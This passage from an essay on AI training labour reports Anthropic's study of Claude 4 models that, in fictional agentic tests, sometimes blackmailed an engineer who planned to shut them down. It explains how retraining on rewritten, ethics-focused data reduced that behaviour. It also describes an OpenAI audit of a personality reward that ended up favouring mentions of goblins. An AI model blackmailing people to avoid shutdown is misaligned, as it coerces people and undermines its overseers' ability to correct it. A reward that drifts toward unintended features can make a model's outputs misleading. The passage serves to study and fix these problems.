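Companies therefore now use compute instead of people for most of the scoring in a training run, but they have also hired more people to supply labels and tasks. One likely reason is that they now want their models to do many more kinds of work. These headcounts don't show how many people the companies would have hired without reward models, or whether the number of human labels per model has gone up or down.

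### A gap in Claude's training

Scoring more answers does not help if the labels behind the scores leave out an important situation. Anthropic found such a gap in the training of Claude 4, its 2025 model family. Researchers placed models in fictional dilemmas where they acted as agents, using tools such as email instead of only answering a user. In one, the model received information that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him.

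Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for such behaviour. Anthropic's alignment training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have generalised badly, or the alignment training might never have covered this kind of situation. They concluded that this gap in coverage was largely responsible. The great majority of the alignment data was ordinary chat data for RLHF, with no agentic tool use. That had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

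The preference model had a similar gap. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios resembling the tests and used an AI judge to select about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these only reduced its average rate of misaligned behaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the preference model's score was even less effective. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like in this setting.

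Changing the content of the examples helped much more. The researchers told the model to think about ethics and transparency while it wrote its answers, then removed those instructions before training. The answers included the model's reasons for declining to misbehave, and training on them reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%.

They got a similar result with far less data by using a very different situation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Claude wrote the dilemma and a first answer, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. Without the rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%.

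Training on the advice data also gave better results on a broader assessment of behaviour. The broader assessment matters because training on near-copies of a test can hide misbehaviour in other situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

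The researchers also added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing chat exercises for reinforcement learning. Test scores improved faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task. The gain was small but significant. Variety in the training situations seems to have mattered even when the users' requests stayed the same.

The case provides little evidence on whether human or AI labels are better, because chat data would have left the same gap whoever labelled it, but it does show how people and AI can divide the work. Claude wrote and revised the advice data, and none of the steps described required a human preference label. People wrote the constitution, designed the tests that exposed the problem, worked out its cause and compared many versions of the training data.

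### How the work is changing

Human labelling now often involves more than choosing the best answer. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers, while Project Lily's also have to summarise the request, identify specific strengths and faults, and justify their ranking. The comments from Ye and Benton's simulated expert were especially valuable, and what human labellers write may be too.

Other contractors create the tasks. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), specialists on Project Stagecraft invent a worker in their own field, define that worker's goals and the documents they must produce, and write realistic prompts. The occupations include soil science, music composition and commercial flying. Handshake reviews each submission twice, then OpenAI reviews it once. A finished task could be used to collect demonstrations,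 preference labels or rubric scores, so its author may influence training without comparing two answers.

People also audit the reward itself, often using AI to search for problems. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes an investigation into why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. The "Nerdy" personality that users could select accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Staff suspected that the personality training was responsible, and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

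The reward for being nerdy had also come to favor mentions of goblins, which anyone reading ChatGPT's answers could notice. Developers might never investigate a preference for a subtler feature, such as agency words.

The evidence for a general shift from routine comparisons to expert work is weaker than these examples suggest. Briefly reports that labelling platforms have moved from generalist to increasingly specialised tasks, but platforms that charge clients for experts have a commercial interest in that description. Higher pay on some projects doesn't show that routine work has declined elsewhere. Measuring the shift would require data on hours worked by task, but the published figures cover only headcounts and hourly rates for particular projects.

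There is even less evidence that annotators are becoming auditors of AI judges. The reviewers in OpenAI's contractor projects check other people's work, and OpenAI itself carried out the goblin investigation. The group that writes rubrics and principles is also much smaller than the thousands who rate answers. The journalist on Outlier applies a rubric, and Project Lily's contractors follow guidelines that OpenAI can change at any time.
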